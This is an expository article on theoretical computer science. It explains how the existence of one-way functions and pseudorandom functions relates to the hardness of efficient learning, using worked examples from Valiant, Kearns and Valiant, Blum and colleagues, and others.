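# The duality between cryptography and efficient learning

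## One-way functions, learnability and the claim that links them

In theoretical computer science, the duality between cryptography and learning is a group of theorems showing that, roughly, secure cryptography is possible exactly when no efficient algorithm can learn to predict the output of every efficient process. One direction is fairly easy to see. A learning algorithm takes examples of an unknown process and predicts how the process will behave on new inputs. If such an algorithm worked on every efficient process, it would work on every cipher. But nobody without the key should be able to predict what a good cipher does to a new message, however many encrypted messages they have already seen, so the algorithm would break the cipher. The other direction is more surprising, and says that if every cipher fails, general-purpose learning algorithms exist.

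Here, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length n of its input, such as n² or 5n³. It may make random choices. An algorithm that takes 2^n steps is not efficient, and no computer could finish running it even when n is a few hundred.

### One-way functions and pseudorandomness

A one-way function is fast to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. In the formal definition, an adversary receives f(x) for a random n-bit string x and wins by finding any x′ with f(x′) = f(x), even if x′ differs from x. An efficiently computable function f is one-way if every efficient adversary's chance of winning shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c as n grows. The standard candidate is multiplication of two large random primes. Computers can multiply them quickly, but nobody has published an efficient way for a conventional computer to recover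 the primes from the product.

A one-way function must be hard to invert on randomly chosen inputs, whereas the conjecture P ≠ NP concerns only the worst case. It holds if, for some problem whose solutions are easy to check, every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs. Cryptography needs more than this because people pick their keys at random, and if only rare inputs are hard, almost no keys are secure. In *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) recall an early hope that a cheat would have to solve an NP-complete problem (one of the hardest problems in NP). They say this hope proved naive, because researchers found algorithms that are fast on average for a great many NP-complete problems. Unlike a problem that is merely hard, a one-way function also lets someone create a hard puzzle with a known solution, by picking x and computing f(x).

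Every cryptographic task, such as encrypting data or signing it electronically, requires one-way functions to exist, as Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) explain in *Average-Case Complexity*. For many tasks, their existence is also enough. Asking whether cryptography is possible is therefore nearly the same as asking whether one-way functions exist.

Random inputs need not be uniformly distributed. A distribution is samplable if an efficient program can generate samples from it using coin flips. The published values f(x) in the game above follow a samplable distribution. Restricting attention to such distributions is less limiting than it may seem because, as Bogdanov and Trevisan remark, one can argue that any distribution that occurs in nature should be samplable.

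Most of the theory uses two further objects. The first, a pseudorandom generator, is an efficient function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from random. Suppose a generator turns 128-bit seeds into outputs of a million bits. It can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 strings of that length, so its outputs are statistically very different from random strings. A test with unlimited time could detect this by trying every seed, but an efficient test cannot try them all. For the generator to count as pseudorandom, every efficient test must output "yes" with the same probability, up to a negligible difference, on the generator's output as on a truly random string.

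A pseudorandom function extends the idea from a string to a table of values. A truly random function from n-bit inputs to one-bit outputs is a table of 2^n independent coin flips, far too many to write down. A pseudorandom function has a short key, and anyone with the key can evaluate the function quickly. An efficient observer without the key cannot tell the function from a truly random one, even after asking for its values at inputs of their choice, one after another.

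If one-way functions, pseudorandom generators or pseudorandom functions exist, then all three do. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983) showed in *How to Construct Random Functions* how to get pseudorandom functions under an assumption about one-way functions. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby later built a pseudorandom generator from an arbitrary one-way function. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) list the equivalence among the standard facts of the field in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*.

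### What counts as learning

The standard definition of efficient learning goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). An unknown rule f, the target, assigns 0 or 1 to every input. The learner knows a class of rules that contains f, for example all rules that a circuit with at most n² logic gates can compute, but not which member is f. It receives labelled examples (x, f(x)), where each x is drawn independently from a distribution D that the learner does not know either. It then outputs a hypothesis h, its guess at f.

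In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its hypothesis disagrees with f on at most an ε share of fresh inputs from D. It must do this for every target rule f in the class and every distribution D, in time polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of f. Servedio (2025) points out in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that both allowances are unavoidable. The learner needs ε because exact correctness could require seeing every rare case, and it needs δ because the sample may be unrepresentative. A weak learner only has to beat random guessing by a margin of 1/polynomial(n).

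Theorists vary this definition in several ways, and some of the theorems hold for one variant and not for its neighbour.

A proper learner must output a hypothesis from the target class, while an improper learner may output any efficient predictor. The distinction matters mostly for negative results. If only proper learning is hard, a learner might still predict perfectly well but be unable to express its predictor in the required form. Cryptography provides hardness for improper learners, which means that no efficient learner can predict the labels well. Servedio notes that hardness results for improper learning rest on average-case assumptions, whereas some results about a fixed hypothesis format need only a worst-case assumption like P ≠ NP.

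In a membership query, the learner chooses an input and asks for its label, rather than relying only on examples it is given. This corresponds to a chosen-plaintext attack in cryptography, in which the attacker sees encryptions of messages they choose.

Agnostic learning does not assume that some rule in the class fits the data. Labels may be noisy, or may follow a pattern that no rule in the class can express, so examples come from an arbitrary joint distribution over inputs and labels. The learner aims to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class. If that rule is right 90% of the time and ε is 0.01, a hypothesis that is right 89% of the time is good enough.

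A PAC learner must succeed on every target, whereas an average-case learner need only succeed on most targets drawn from a samplable distribution. Blum, Furst and colleagues introduced a model of this kind in *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems* (1993) because the usual definition fits cryptography badly. Under that definition, an algorithm fails if it learns every rule when n is even but misses a scattered few when n is odd, even though a cipher that fell to such an algorithm would be useless. In their model, the target comes from one fixed distribution and the inputs from another, and the measure of success is the chance of labelling one fresh input correctly, averaged over everything random in the experiment. *A Theory of Heuristic Learnability* (2021) gives a closely related definition, in which the learner must handle all but an η share of the targets in time polynomial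 in 1/η as well as in the usual parameters.

### Time is the obstacle, data is not

Examples of an efficient rule with a short description contain enough information to learn it, as a short probability argument shows. If such a rule is hard to learn, a lack of information is not the reason.

Suppose the target has a description of s bits in some fixed language. There are then at most 2^s candidate rules. Consider a learner that draws m examples and returns any candidate that agrees with all of them (there is at least one, since the target itself agrees). Call a candidate bad if it errs on more than an ε share of inputs. A given bad candidate agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability at most

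(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm).

There are at most 2^s bad candidates, so the chance that even one of them survives all m examples is at most 2^s · e^(−εm). The learner wants this to be no more than δ. Taking logarithms and solving for m gives

m ≥ (s ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth published the theorem in 1987. Goldberg and colleagues present it as a formal version of Occam's razor, because there are too few short explanations for a seriously wrong one to fit a lot of data by luck. The formula depends on the length of the rules' descriptions, but not on any other feature of the rules or on the distribution D.

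For s = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, s ln 2 is about 693 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6. Dividing their sum by ε gives m ≈ 69,800 examples, which is a small dataset, and doubling the length of the description only about doubles that number. But the learner also has to find a candidate that fits the examples, and the naive way is to go through the whole list, which has 2^1000 entries, or about 10^301. A machine that had tested a billion billion rules per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36.

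The same arithmetic applies to a pseudorandom function with a 1,000-bit key, because each key describes one rule. After about 70,000 input-output pairs, any key that fits them all will almost certainly predict the function correctly on at least 99% of random inputs. The pairs therefore contain enough information to predict the function, and its only protection is the time needed to find a key that fits.

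Having exponentially many candidate rules does not by itself make a search hard. There are exponentially many linear threshold functions, which output 1 when a weighted sum of the input bits passes some threshold, but linear programming finds one that fits the sample in polynomial time without trying them all. If P equalled NP, every class of efficiently computable rules with short descriptions could also be searched in polynomial time, because checking a rule against the sample is quick and so finding one that fits is an NP search problem. Any claim that such a class is hard to learn therefore presupposes at least P ≠ NP, and in practice the proofs assume much more.

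Extra data can sometimes reduce the computing time a learner needs. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes a class, constructed by Decatur, Goldreich and Ron, that a learner with unlimited time could learn from few examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, an efficient learner needs many more examples to learn the same class, but it succeeds when given them. For the rules that figure in the duality, however, no amount of data that an efficient algorithm could read is enough.

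### The duality

If one-way functions exist, some class of efficiently computable rules has no efficient learner. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) states the standard version: for some fixed polynomial q, there is a class of rules, all computable by circuits with at most q(n) gates, that no efficient algorithm can learn, even weakly, improperly and on uniformly random inputs. Membership queries do not help. The hard rules are pseudorandom functions, and they are hard to learn for a typical key, so average-case learning fails along with PAC learning.

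If one-way functions do not exist, average-case learning is possible for any rules that small circuits compute, provided the rules and the inputs are drawn from samplable distributions. For each such pair of distributions, some efficient algorithm predicts the labels of fresh inputs with high accuracy, on average over the choice of rule. More generally, an efficient algorithm can predict how almost any efficiently generated sequence will continue. Impagliazzo and Levin meant this when they wrote that "universal extrapolation is possible precisely when cryptography is not."

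Together, the two implications mean that one-way functions exist exactly when average-case learning of efficient rules is infeasible. This equivalence has two qualifications. First, a function might be hard to invert at some input lengths and easy at others, and then neither cryptography nor learning would work at every length. Impagliazzo and Levin observe that the trade-off then holds separately for each range of lengths. Second, for PAC learning, the only proved implication is that one-way functions make learning infeasible. Nobody knows how to get from the absence of one-way functions to a learner that succeeds on every target.

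Nobody has proved which side of the duality holds. Proving that one-way functions exist would also prove P ≠ NP, and proving that they don't would require an inverter for every candidate. Even a proof of P ≠ NP might not settle the question, because we could live in what Impagliazzo named Pessiland, a hypothetical world with hard problems but no cryptography. Most working cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist. The practical success of machine learning is poor evidence for the other side because, as Goldberg and colleagues point out, the theorems concern unrestricted circuits, and deployed learning algorithms are not known to learn those or to break standard cryptography.

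The easy half of the duality dates from the start of learning theory in 1984, when Valiant remarked that if a cipher withstands chosen-plaintext attack, its encryption function is easy to compute but nobody can learn it. He called this "circumstantial evidence from cryptography" that small circuits are not learnable in general. Impagliazzo and Levin stated both directions in 1990, in a conference paper that left the details of the proofs to a final version. Three years later, Blum and colleagues gave explicit constructions that turn a learning problem that is hard on average into a one-way function, a pseudorandom generator or a private-key cryptosystem. Several precise equivalences followed in the 2020s. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) proves that one-way functions exist exactly when it is hard, on at least a modest share of random strings, to compute the length of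 the shortest program that prints the string within a given polynomial time. In *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) derived a range of strong learning algorithms from the non-existence of one-way functions. *Hardness of Quantum Distribution Learning and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) credits them with showing that one-way functions exist exactly when it is hard on average to use samples from an unknown samplable distribution to produce a program that generates more like them.

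## How pseudorandom functions make learning hard

An efficient learner for pseudorandom functions could be turned into an efficient test that distinguishes them from random functions, and by definition no such test exists.

### From a learner to a test

Suppose an efficient algorithm L learns a family of pseudorandom functions, with n-bit inputs and one-bit labels, from uniformly random examples. A tester can query an oracle, a black box that returns the label of any input the tester submits. The box contains either a function from the family with a random key or a truly random function, and the tester has to decide which. The tester proceeds as follows.

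1. Run L. Whenever L requests an example, pick a random input x, ask the oracle for its label, and hand L the pair.
2. When L outputs a hypothesis h, draw 1,000 fresh random inputs.
3. Count the inputs on which h agrees with the oracle.
4. Answer "pseudorandom" if there are more than 550 hits, and "random" otherwise.

Suppose L's hypotheses are right 60% of the time. If the box holds a pseudorandom function, L is learning the kind of function it is assumed to be able to learn, and the tester should count about 600 hits, with a standard deviation of about 15. If the box holds a random function, the label of every input that L has not seen is an independent coin flip, so no algorithm can predict it better than chance. The tester then counts about 500 hits, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 16. The threshold of 550 is about three standard deviations from both averages, so the tester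 is wrong roughly one time in a thousand.

L could beat chance on a random function only if a fresh input repeated one of its examples. With 100-bit inputs and a million examples, the probability of a repeat is below 10^−24 per fresh input.

The whole procedure runs in polynomial time, so it contradicts the assumption that the functions were pseudorandom, and L cannot exist. The argument works even if L is only slightly better than guessing. If L is right 51% of the time, the tester can draw 100,000 fresh inputs and expect about 51,000 correct predictions, compared with 50,000 ± 158 for a random function. In general, detecting an edge of 1/n^c over guessing takes about n^(2c) fresh inputs, which is still polynomial. L also needn't work for every key. If it reaches 60% accuracy for one key in ten, the tester outputs "pseudorandom" about 10% of the time when the function is pseudorandom and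 about 0.1% of the time when it is random. Pseudorandomness rules out a gap that large, so the functions are hard to learn for typical keys as well as for the worst ones.

*Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) gives a simpler version with a single fresh input, in which the test outputs whether L labelled that input correctly. One trial is weak evidence, but the definition concerns only probabilities, and the probability of a correct label differs between pseudorandom and truly random functions by L's edge over guessing.

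Goldreich and colleagues described a harder test for pseudorandom functions whose values are n-bit strings. An algorithm queries the function on inputs of its choice, then picks a new input x. It receives the true value f(x) and a random string, in random order, and must identify which is f(x). For a pseudorandom function, no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than chance, so an efficient learner could not even recognise the right answer when shown it. Their paper's epigraph is a remark by Alan Turing, who had put a small program on a Manchester computer that returned one sixteen-figure number when given another. Turing defied anyone to predict its output for numbers they had not tried.

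### Why queries and free-form hypotheses do not help

If L makes membership queries, the tester passes them to the oracle and returns the answers. This is a legitimate test because the definition of a pseudorandom function lets the tester choose inputs. When the oracle is a truly random function, L still sees only polynomially many labels, and they contain no information about the labels of other inputs.

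Improper learning doesn't help because the tester only runs h on inputs, so h can be a circuit, a neural network or anything else that runs fast. The limit on running time is needed because a learner could otherwise output its examples together with the instruction "search all keys for one that fits, then apply it", which would move the exponential search from training to prediction. Servedio therefore counts a learner as efficient only if its hypotheses are also quick to evaluate.

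Some classes are hard only for proper learners, which must output a hypothesis from the class itself. One example is the class of rules of the form "A or B", where A and B each require certain input bits to have certain values. Finding a good hypothesis of that form is NP-hard, but Kearns and Valiant recall in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that an efficient algorithm can learn these rules if its hypothesis may take a different form. Allowing other forms of hypothesis does not make pseudorandom functions efficiently learnable.

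### Building the functions from a generator

Bogdanov and Rosen note in *Pseudorandom Functions* that Goldreich and colleagues' construction works with any pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its seed. Let G be such a generator, taking n bits to 2n bits, and let G₀(s) and G₁(s) be the first and second halves of its output on seed s.

Now put the key s at the root of a binary tree. Its left child is G₀(s), its right child is G₁(s), and every node below produces its two children in the same way. After n levels the tree has 2^n leaves, one for each n-bit input. To evaluate the function, start at the root and read the input as directions, going left on 0 and right on 1:

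f_s(x₁x₂…x_n) = G_{x_n}( … G_{x₂}(G_{x₁}(s)) … ).

With n = 3, for example, f_s(011) = G₁(G₁(G₀(s))). Each leaf is an n-bit string, and its first bit can serve as a 0–1 label. For n = 128, the tree has 2^128 leaves, but computing a single value takes only 128 calls to G.

We can show that the result looks random by replacing the tree with random strings from the top down. In version i, the nodes at level i are independent random strings, and G computes everything below them. Version 0 is the real construction, and version n is a truly random function. If an observer can tell version 0 from version n with advantage ε, then for some i they can tell version i from version i + 1 with advantage at least ε/n.

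Those neighbouring versions differ only at level i + 1, where each pair of siblings is either an output of G on a random seed or 2n random bits. An observer who makes q queries reaches at most q such pairs. Anyone with q strings of unknown origin could therefore place them in the tree as the queries came and use the observer to test whether they came from G. Replacing the strings one at a time and averaging as before gives an advantage of at least ε/(nq) in distinguishing a single output of G from a random string. If ε is not negligible, neither is ε/(nq), so G is not a pseudorandom generator.

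### Hard rules inside decryption

The tree shows that some polynomial-size circuits are unlearnable, but few people hoped to learn all of them. Learning theorists mostly work on much weaker classes, such as Boolean formulas (circuits whose gates each feed only one other gate) or finite automata (machines that have finitely many states and read a string once, bit by bit). Kearns and Valiant asked how simple a rule can be and still be hard to learn, and found their examples in public-key cryptography.

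In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore encrypt messages and collect as many pairs of ciphertext and message as she likes. These pairs are labelled examples of the decryption function. If she could learn the function from these examples, she could decrypt the messages other people send to the key holder.

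An RSA public key consists of an exponent e and a number N that is the product of two secret primes. The ciphertext for x is y = x^e mod N, the remainder when x^e is divided by N. The key's owner uses a secret exponent d to recover x as y^d mod N. Kearns and Valiant took the last bit of x as the label of y. Alexi, Chor, Goldreich and Schnorr had shown that anyone who can predict this bit slightly better than chance can recover all of x, so even a weak learner would break RSA.

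Computing y^d seems to require a fairly deep circuit, since it takes a long chain of squarings. Kearns and Valiant put the squarings into the examples, so that each input lists y, y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on, modulo N. The list reveals no extra information, because anyone can compute it from y and N, but it leaves the rule much less to compute. For example, with the toy values N = 33, e = 7 and d = 3, the message 5 has the ciphertext 14, and the list begins 14, 31, 4, 16. Since 3 = 1 + 2, someone who knows d multiplies the first two entries to get 434, then takes the remainder, which is 5. At realistic sizes, a circuit whose depth is only proportional to log n can multiply the right entries and take the remainder, and every such circuit has an equivalent formula of polynomial size.

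Kearns and Valiant concluded that even weakly learning small Boolean formulas would be enough to break RSA and to factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The same holds for learning finite automata and threshold circuits of some constant depth. These circuits are a simple kind of neural network, built from gates that output 1 when at least a set number of their inputs are 1.

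Proving that the simpler rules are hard to learn requires stronger assumptions. RSA could be insecure even if one-way functions exist, and a large quantum computer would break it. Later work derives hardness for halfspaces and neural networks from lattice problems instead. Kearns and Valiant thought specific assumptions were unavoidable here, because the mere existence of some public-key function implies nothing about the hard rules except that they have polynomial-size circuits.

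### When queries help and when they don't

Kearns and Valiant considered learners that receive only random examples. Some of their constructions would fail against learners that can also query inputs they choose. In the version based on factoring, encryption amounts to squaring modulo N, so a query returns one bit of a square root. By making such queries, a learner can reconstruct whole roots. It can then square a number z and recover a root other than z and −z, which reveals the factors of N.

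Angluin had already found an efficient algorithm that learns finite automata with membership queries, but learning them from random examples alone is as hard as factoring. Membership queries make the same difference for formulas in which each variable appears only once.

*When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (Angluin and Kharitonov, 1991) showed that membership queries do not make general formulas easy to learn. When the target is a decryption function, a membership query is a request to decrypt a ciphertext of the attacker's choice. Naor and Yung had recently designed a public-key system that remains secure against an attacker who can make such requests before seeing the ciphertext to be broken. Angluin and Kharitonov combined systems of this kind with the trick of putting extra computation into the examples. Under the same number-theoretic assumptions as before, they proved that Boolean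 formulas, constant-depth threshold circuits, and rules that accept a string when several finite automata all accept it are hard to learn even with queries.

Their second argument uses digital signatures and covers DNF formulas, which are ORs of ANDs such as "(x₁ and not x₃) or (x₂ and x₅)". They worked it out for the mirror-image class, ANDs of ORs. Nobody knew whether either class was learnable. They turn a target formula into a slightly larger one that accepts x only if it comes with a valid signature of x. The examples include signatures, but the learner can't sign anything itself. A query about a new x without a valid signature gets the answer 0, whatever the original formula does, and a query with a valid signature would require a forgery. So the learner could have worked out the answers to its queries alone. If suitably strong one-way functions exist, DNF formulas are therefore either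 learnable without queries or unlearnable even with them.

This dichotomy depends on letting the inputs follow almost any distribution, including ones the learner could not sample from by itself. Angluin and Kharitonov left open whether queries might help in learning DNF formulas when the learner can sample from the input distribution by itself.

### Hardness on ordinary inputs

These examples use artificial inputs, random ciphertexts with their successive squares attached, and a learner that fails on them might still do well on uniformly random inputs. *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-specific Learning* (Kharitonov, 1993) shows that if factoring Blum integers is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn formulas or constant-depth threshold circuits even weakly on uniform inputs, with or without queries.

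Kharitonov used the generator of Blum, Blum and Shub, which repeatedly squares a number modulo N and outputs the last bit each time. The natural hard rule takes a position i and returns the ith output bit. A small formula can compute this rule, but the known proof that the output bits look random together covered only an unbroken run of polynomially many bits, not bits from widely scattered positions. Kharitonov therefore restricted the rule to the last k bits of the input, so that the labels come from a table of 2^k consecutive output bits, and included the rules for every k from 1 to n in the class.

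Suppose n = 100 and a learner that takes n² = 10,000 steps is right 51% of the time. With k = 20, the table has about a million bits. The learner has seen at most 1% of them, so it would be right at most 50.5% of the time if the bits were truly random. The difference in accuracy distinguishes the generator's output from random bits. A slower learner could memorise the whole table, but a larger k would make the table too big for that learner as well. No single polynomial-time algorithm can learn the entire class, although each table of polynomial size is easy for some polynomial-time algorithm.

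Kharitonov extended the result to every input distribution except those on which weak learning is trivial. It is trivial when two independent draws coincide with probability at least 1/polynomial(n), because a learner can then beat chance on any rule by remembering one labelled example and guessing on everything else. On all other distributions, learning formulas is as hard as factoring, provided that factoring is also hard for non-uniform algorithms, which may use a different circuit for each input length.

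### What the learner for shallow circuits rules out

Some circuits are too shallow to compute fully pseudorandom functions. Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993) studied constant-depth circuits built from NOT gates and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. Their algorithm learns these circuits from uniformly random examples in quasi-polynomial time, which here means n raised to a power of log n that grows with the circuit's depth. If n = 1,024, then n^(log n) is 2^100, far more than any practical polynomial but far less than 2^1,024.

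Linial, Mansour and Nisan's method relies on the fact that every Boolean function, with its labels written as +1 and −1, is a weighted sum of parity functions. A parity function indicates whether an odd number of the bits in a fixed subset are 1. The three proved that for shallow circuits, nearly all the weight is on parities of small subsets. The learner estimates these weights by averaging the product of label and parity across its examples, then adds up the weighted parities and predicts the sign of the sum.

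Feeding this algorithm to the tester gives a quasi-polynomial attack on any pseudorandom function that a constant-depth circuit computes, even if the attacker sees only random inputs. Such a function cannot have the near-exponential security that cryptographers usually want. An attacker who can make queries needs only polynomial time. The attacker picks a random input, flips one random bit, and checks whether the label changes. A random function's label changes half the time, but a constant-depth circuit's label rarely does. Constant-depth circuits therefore cannot compute pseudorandom functions in the usual sense, which allows queries.

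Rules computed by constant-depth circuits can be hard to learn even when they are easy to distinguish from random functions. Kharitonov assumed that factoring n-bit Blum integers takes at least about 2^(n^c) steps for some constant c > 0, and then used numbers with only (log n)^γ bits. If γ is large enough, factoring even these small numbers takes longer than any polynomial in n, while a constant-depth circuit can do the arithmetic that the pseudorandom generator needs. His lower bound has the same form as the running time of Linial, Mansour and Nisan's algorithm, so under his assumption nobody can improve that algorithm by much. His hard rules ignore most of their input bits, and an observer who flips one of those bits will soon notice that the labels never change. This shows that the rule is not random, but it doesn't help to predict the labels.

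### Training on the wrong distribution

In all these results, the learner is trained and tested on the same distribution. Pérez-Guijarro proved that, if one-way functions exist, this isn't always best for the learner. Some classes are learnable for a given test distribution only by training on a different one, even when the learner may use the best efficient algorithm for each training distribution.

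One construction takes a family of pseudorandom functions with n-bit keys and changes each function on n inputs, the binary strings for 0, 1, …, n − 1, so that each of these special inputs is labeled with a different bit of the key. Suppose the test distribution is uniform. A learner that also trains on uniform inputs will almost never see a special one (for n = 128 the chance is 2^−121 per example), so it is in effect learning an ordinary pseudorandom function and can only guess. A learner that trains only on special inputs, drawn uniformly, needs about 700 examples on average to see all 128 of them. It then has the key and can label every input correctly.

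A learner with membership queries could ask for the n special labels, so changing the training distribution in this example helps in the same way as well-chosen queries. A learner with unlimited computing time would need neither. Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that the example relies on a few inputs being far more informative than the rest. He leaves open whether more natural classes behave this way and whether the effect requires one-way functions.

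## How a hard learning problem yields cryptography

Pseudorandom functions are hard to learn. Blum and colleagues proved a converse in 1993, showing that any learning problem that is hard on average gives a pseudorandom generator. The generator outputs a list of labelled examples.

### The generator

Suppose an efficient program picks a target rule f using p random bits, and the inputs are uniformly random n-bit strings. The generator uses the first p bits of its seed to pick f and treats the rest as m inputs, x₁ to x_m. It outputs

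x₁, …, x_m, f(x₁), …, f(x_m).

The generator's output is a training set for f. The generator copies the inputs from its seed, so they are truly random, and only the labels could make the output distinguishable from random bits. If f is hard to learn, the labels look random too.

The seed has p + mn bits and the output has mn + m, so the generator stretches its seed whenever m is greater than p. With p = 1,000, n = 100 and m = 2,000, it turns 201,000 bits into 202,000. A larger m gives more extra bits, but the output is never more than 1 + 1/n times as long as the seed, because each additional label requires another n-bit input.

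### From a distinguisher to a learner

The proof shows that anyone who could tell the output from random bits could also learn f. Suppose there are 1,000 labels, and some efficient test T outputs 1 with probability 0.1 higher on the generator's output than on a random string. (If the probability is lower instead, swap T's two answers.)

Yao's hybrid argument, from 1982, replaces random labels with correct ones, one at a time. In version i, the first i labels are correct and the rest are coin flips. Version 0 is a random string, and version 1,000 is the generator's output. The probability that T outputs 1 rises by 0.1 over the 1,000 steps, an average of 0.0001 per step.

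Versions i − 1 and i differ only in label i, so T is slightly more likely to output 1 when that label is correct. The learner can therefore predict f(x) for a new input x as follows.

1. Pick i at random from 1 to 1,000 and put i − 1 labelled examples of f in the first positions.
2. Put x in position i, and fill the later positions with random inputs and coin-flip labels.
3. Run T once with 0 as the label of x and once with 1.
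4. If T outputs 1 for exactly one of the two labels, predict that label. Otherwise flip a coin.

Let a be the probability that T outputs 1 when label i is correct, and b the probability when it is wrong. In version i the label is correct, so T outputs 1 with probability a. In version i − 1 the label is a coin flip, so T outputs 1 with probability (a + b)/2. The gap between the versions is therefore (a − b)/2. The learner is right with probability ½ + (a − b)/2, so its edge over guessing equals this gap. Averaged over i, it is right 50.01% of the time. Goldberg and colleagues give a weaker general bound, ½ + ε/(2ℓ) for advantage ε over ℓ labels, which is 50.005% here.

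An edge of 0.0001 is tiny, but weak learning requires only an edge of at least 1/polynomial(n). The learner's edge meets this bound if T's advantage is at least 1/polynomial(n) and the number of labels is polynomial. So if no efficient algorithm can weakly learn f on average, no such T exists and the generator is pseudorandom.

### What the theorem assumes

The most important assumption is that the inputs do not depend on the choice of target. Kearns and Valiant's RSA rules do not satisfy this assumption as they stand, because the ciphertexts depend on the same primes as the secret exponent. Later work allows any samplable joint distribution of inputs and labels, and so also covers agnostic learning.

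The rules must have short descriptions and be quick to evaluate. They must also be hard to learn at every large input length, because a learner that works at some length would break the generator at that length.

Finally, even weak learning must be hard, because if only highly accurate prediction is hard, the labels may be visibly non-random (90% of them might be 1, for instance). In that case Blum and colleagues obtain a one-way function instead, and the inputs may follow any samplable distribution. The function maps the random bits that select the target and the inputs to the same list as before.

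Suppose the rules have 1,000-bit descriptions and an efficient algorithm inverts this function 99% of the time. When it succeeds, it returns random bits that select a rule f′ that fits all the labels. By the Occam calculation, about 70,000 examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 99%, that every rule that fits them is wrong on at most 1% of inputs. A failed inversion, an unrepresentative set of examples, and an error by f′ on a fresh input each add at most 1% to the chance of a wrong label, so f′ labels a fresh input correctly at least 97% of the time. If no efficient learner can do that, no efficient algorithm inverts the function 99% of the time. This is a weak kind of one-wayness, since an algorithm might still succeed 98% of the time, but evaluating many independent copies at once gives a one-way function in the usual sense.

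### Ciphers and a simple candidate

A hard learning problem also gives a private-key cipher. The two parties share a description of f as their key. To send a bit b, the sender draws random inputs until f labels one of them b, then transmits that input. If the labels are balanced, this takes two draws per bit on average. The recipient decrypts by evaluating f on the input. As with Kearns and Valiant's public-key systems, breaking the cipher amounts to learning the decryption rule. The cipher therefore withstands chosen-plaintext attacks if f is hard to learn even weakly. If f stays hard to learn with membership queries, the cipher also withstands attackers who can request decryptions.

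Blum and colleagues proposed a candidate for such a problem that uses two disjoint random sets A and B, each containing log n of the n input positions. Each input's label is the exclusive-or of the parity of its bits in A and the majority of its bits in B. They believed that predicting these labels from uniformly random examples even slightly better than chance would take "profoundly new ideas".

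For n = 1,024, each set has 10 positions, so the label depends on only 20 of the 1,024 input bits. Once we know which 20 bits matter, a table of about a million entries describes the rule, but finding those bits is hard. Because of the parity, the label is uncorrelated with any group of bits that leaves out even one member of A. Without the majority, a learner could find A by solving linear equations, but the majority makes many of those equations false. There are about 10^47 ways to choose the two sets. In general the number of choices is quasi-polynomial in n, so a brute-force attack takes more than polynomial time but much less than 2^n.

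Membership queries make the problem easy. The learner takes a random input, flips one bit, and checks whether the label changes. The label always changes if the bit is in A, changes about a quarter of the time if the bit is in B, and never changes otherwise. With n = 1,024, about forty trials per bit are almost certainly enough to identify both sets.

Rules that are simple to evaluate but hard to learn make cryptography fast. The generator computes its labels with m copies of the same circuit running side by side, so if the circuits for picking and evaluating f are shallow, the whole generator is shallow and runs quickly on parallel hardware. If f is a DNF formula, decryption needs only one layer of AND gates and an OR. General methods for turning a one-way function into a generator may lose this advantage. In 1993 nobody knew how to convert a one-way function with polylogarithmic circuit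 depth into a generator whose depth was also polylogarithmic. Blum and colleagues argued that a simple class becomes a more credible basis for this kind of cryptography as learning theorists keep failing to learn it. They gave a separate generator based on parities with noisy labels.

### Reusing the seed

The first generator needs n fresh random bits for each label. Nisan and Wigderson had found a way to reuse seed bits by letting the inputs overlap slightly. Blum and colleagues used this method to get n⁴ labels from n² random bits, plus the p bits that select f. Each input consists of n of the n² bits, and any two inputs share at most log n positions.

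For n = 16, we can arrange the 256 bits in a 16 × 16 grid. Each polynomial of degree at most 3 over the field with 16 elements selects one position per column, which gives a 16-bit input. There are 16⁴ = 65,536 such polynomials, and any two of them select the same position in at most three columns.

The proof again turns a distinguisher into a learner, but now the learner needs membership queries. The hybrid argument gives a predictor that guesses one of the labels from the seed bits and the earlier labels. To predict f(x), the learner places x in that label's seed positions and fixes all the other seed bits in advance. The earlier labels can depend on x because their inputs may share bits with it. In the example, each earlier input shares at most three bits with x and so has at most eight possible values, and the learner can query f on all eight before it receives x. For general n, there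 are at most n values for each of at most n⁴ inputs, so n⁵ queries are enough. Random examples would almost never include these inputs.

The longer output therefore requires the stronger assumption that f is hard to learn even with membership queries, which the parity-and-majority rule does not satisfy.

### From circuit lower bounds to learning algorithms

The same argument can produce learning algorithms that don't rely on unproved assumptions. If a test breaks the Nisan–Wigderson generator for a class of rules, the reconstruction procedure turns that test into a learner for the class. Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues (2016) found such tests in existing proofs that certain circuits cannot compute certain functions.

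Razborov and Rudich had observed that these proofs typically contain an efficient test of a function's complete table of values. The test rejects every function that a small circuit of the given type computes, but accepts a large share of all functions. They called such proofs natural proofs. A natural proof against general polynomial-size circuits would break every pseudorandom generator, but researchers have natural proofs against weaker types of circuit.

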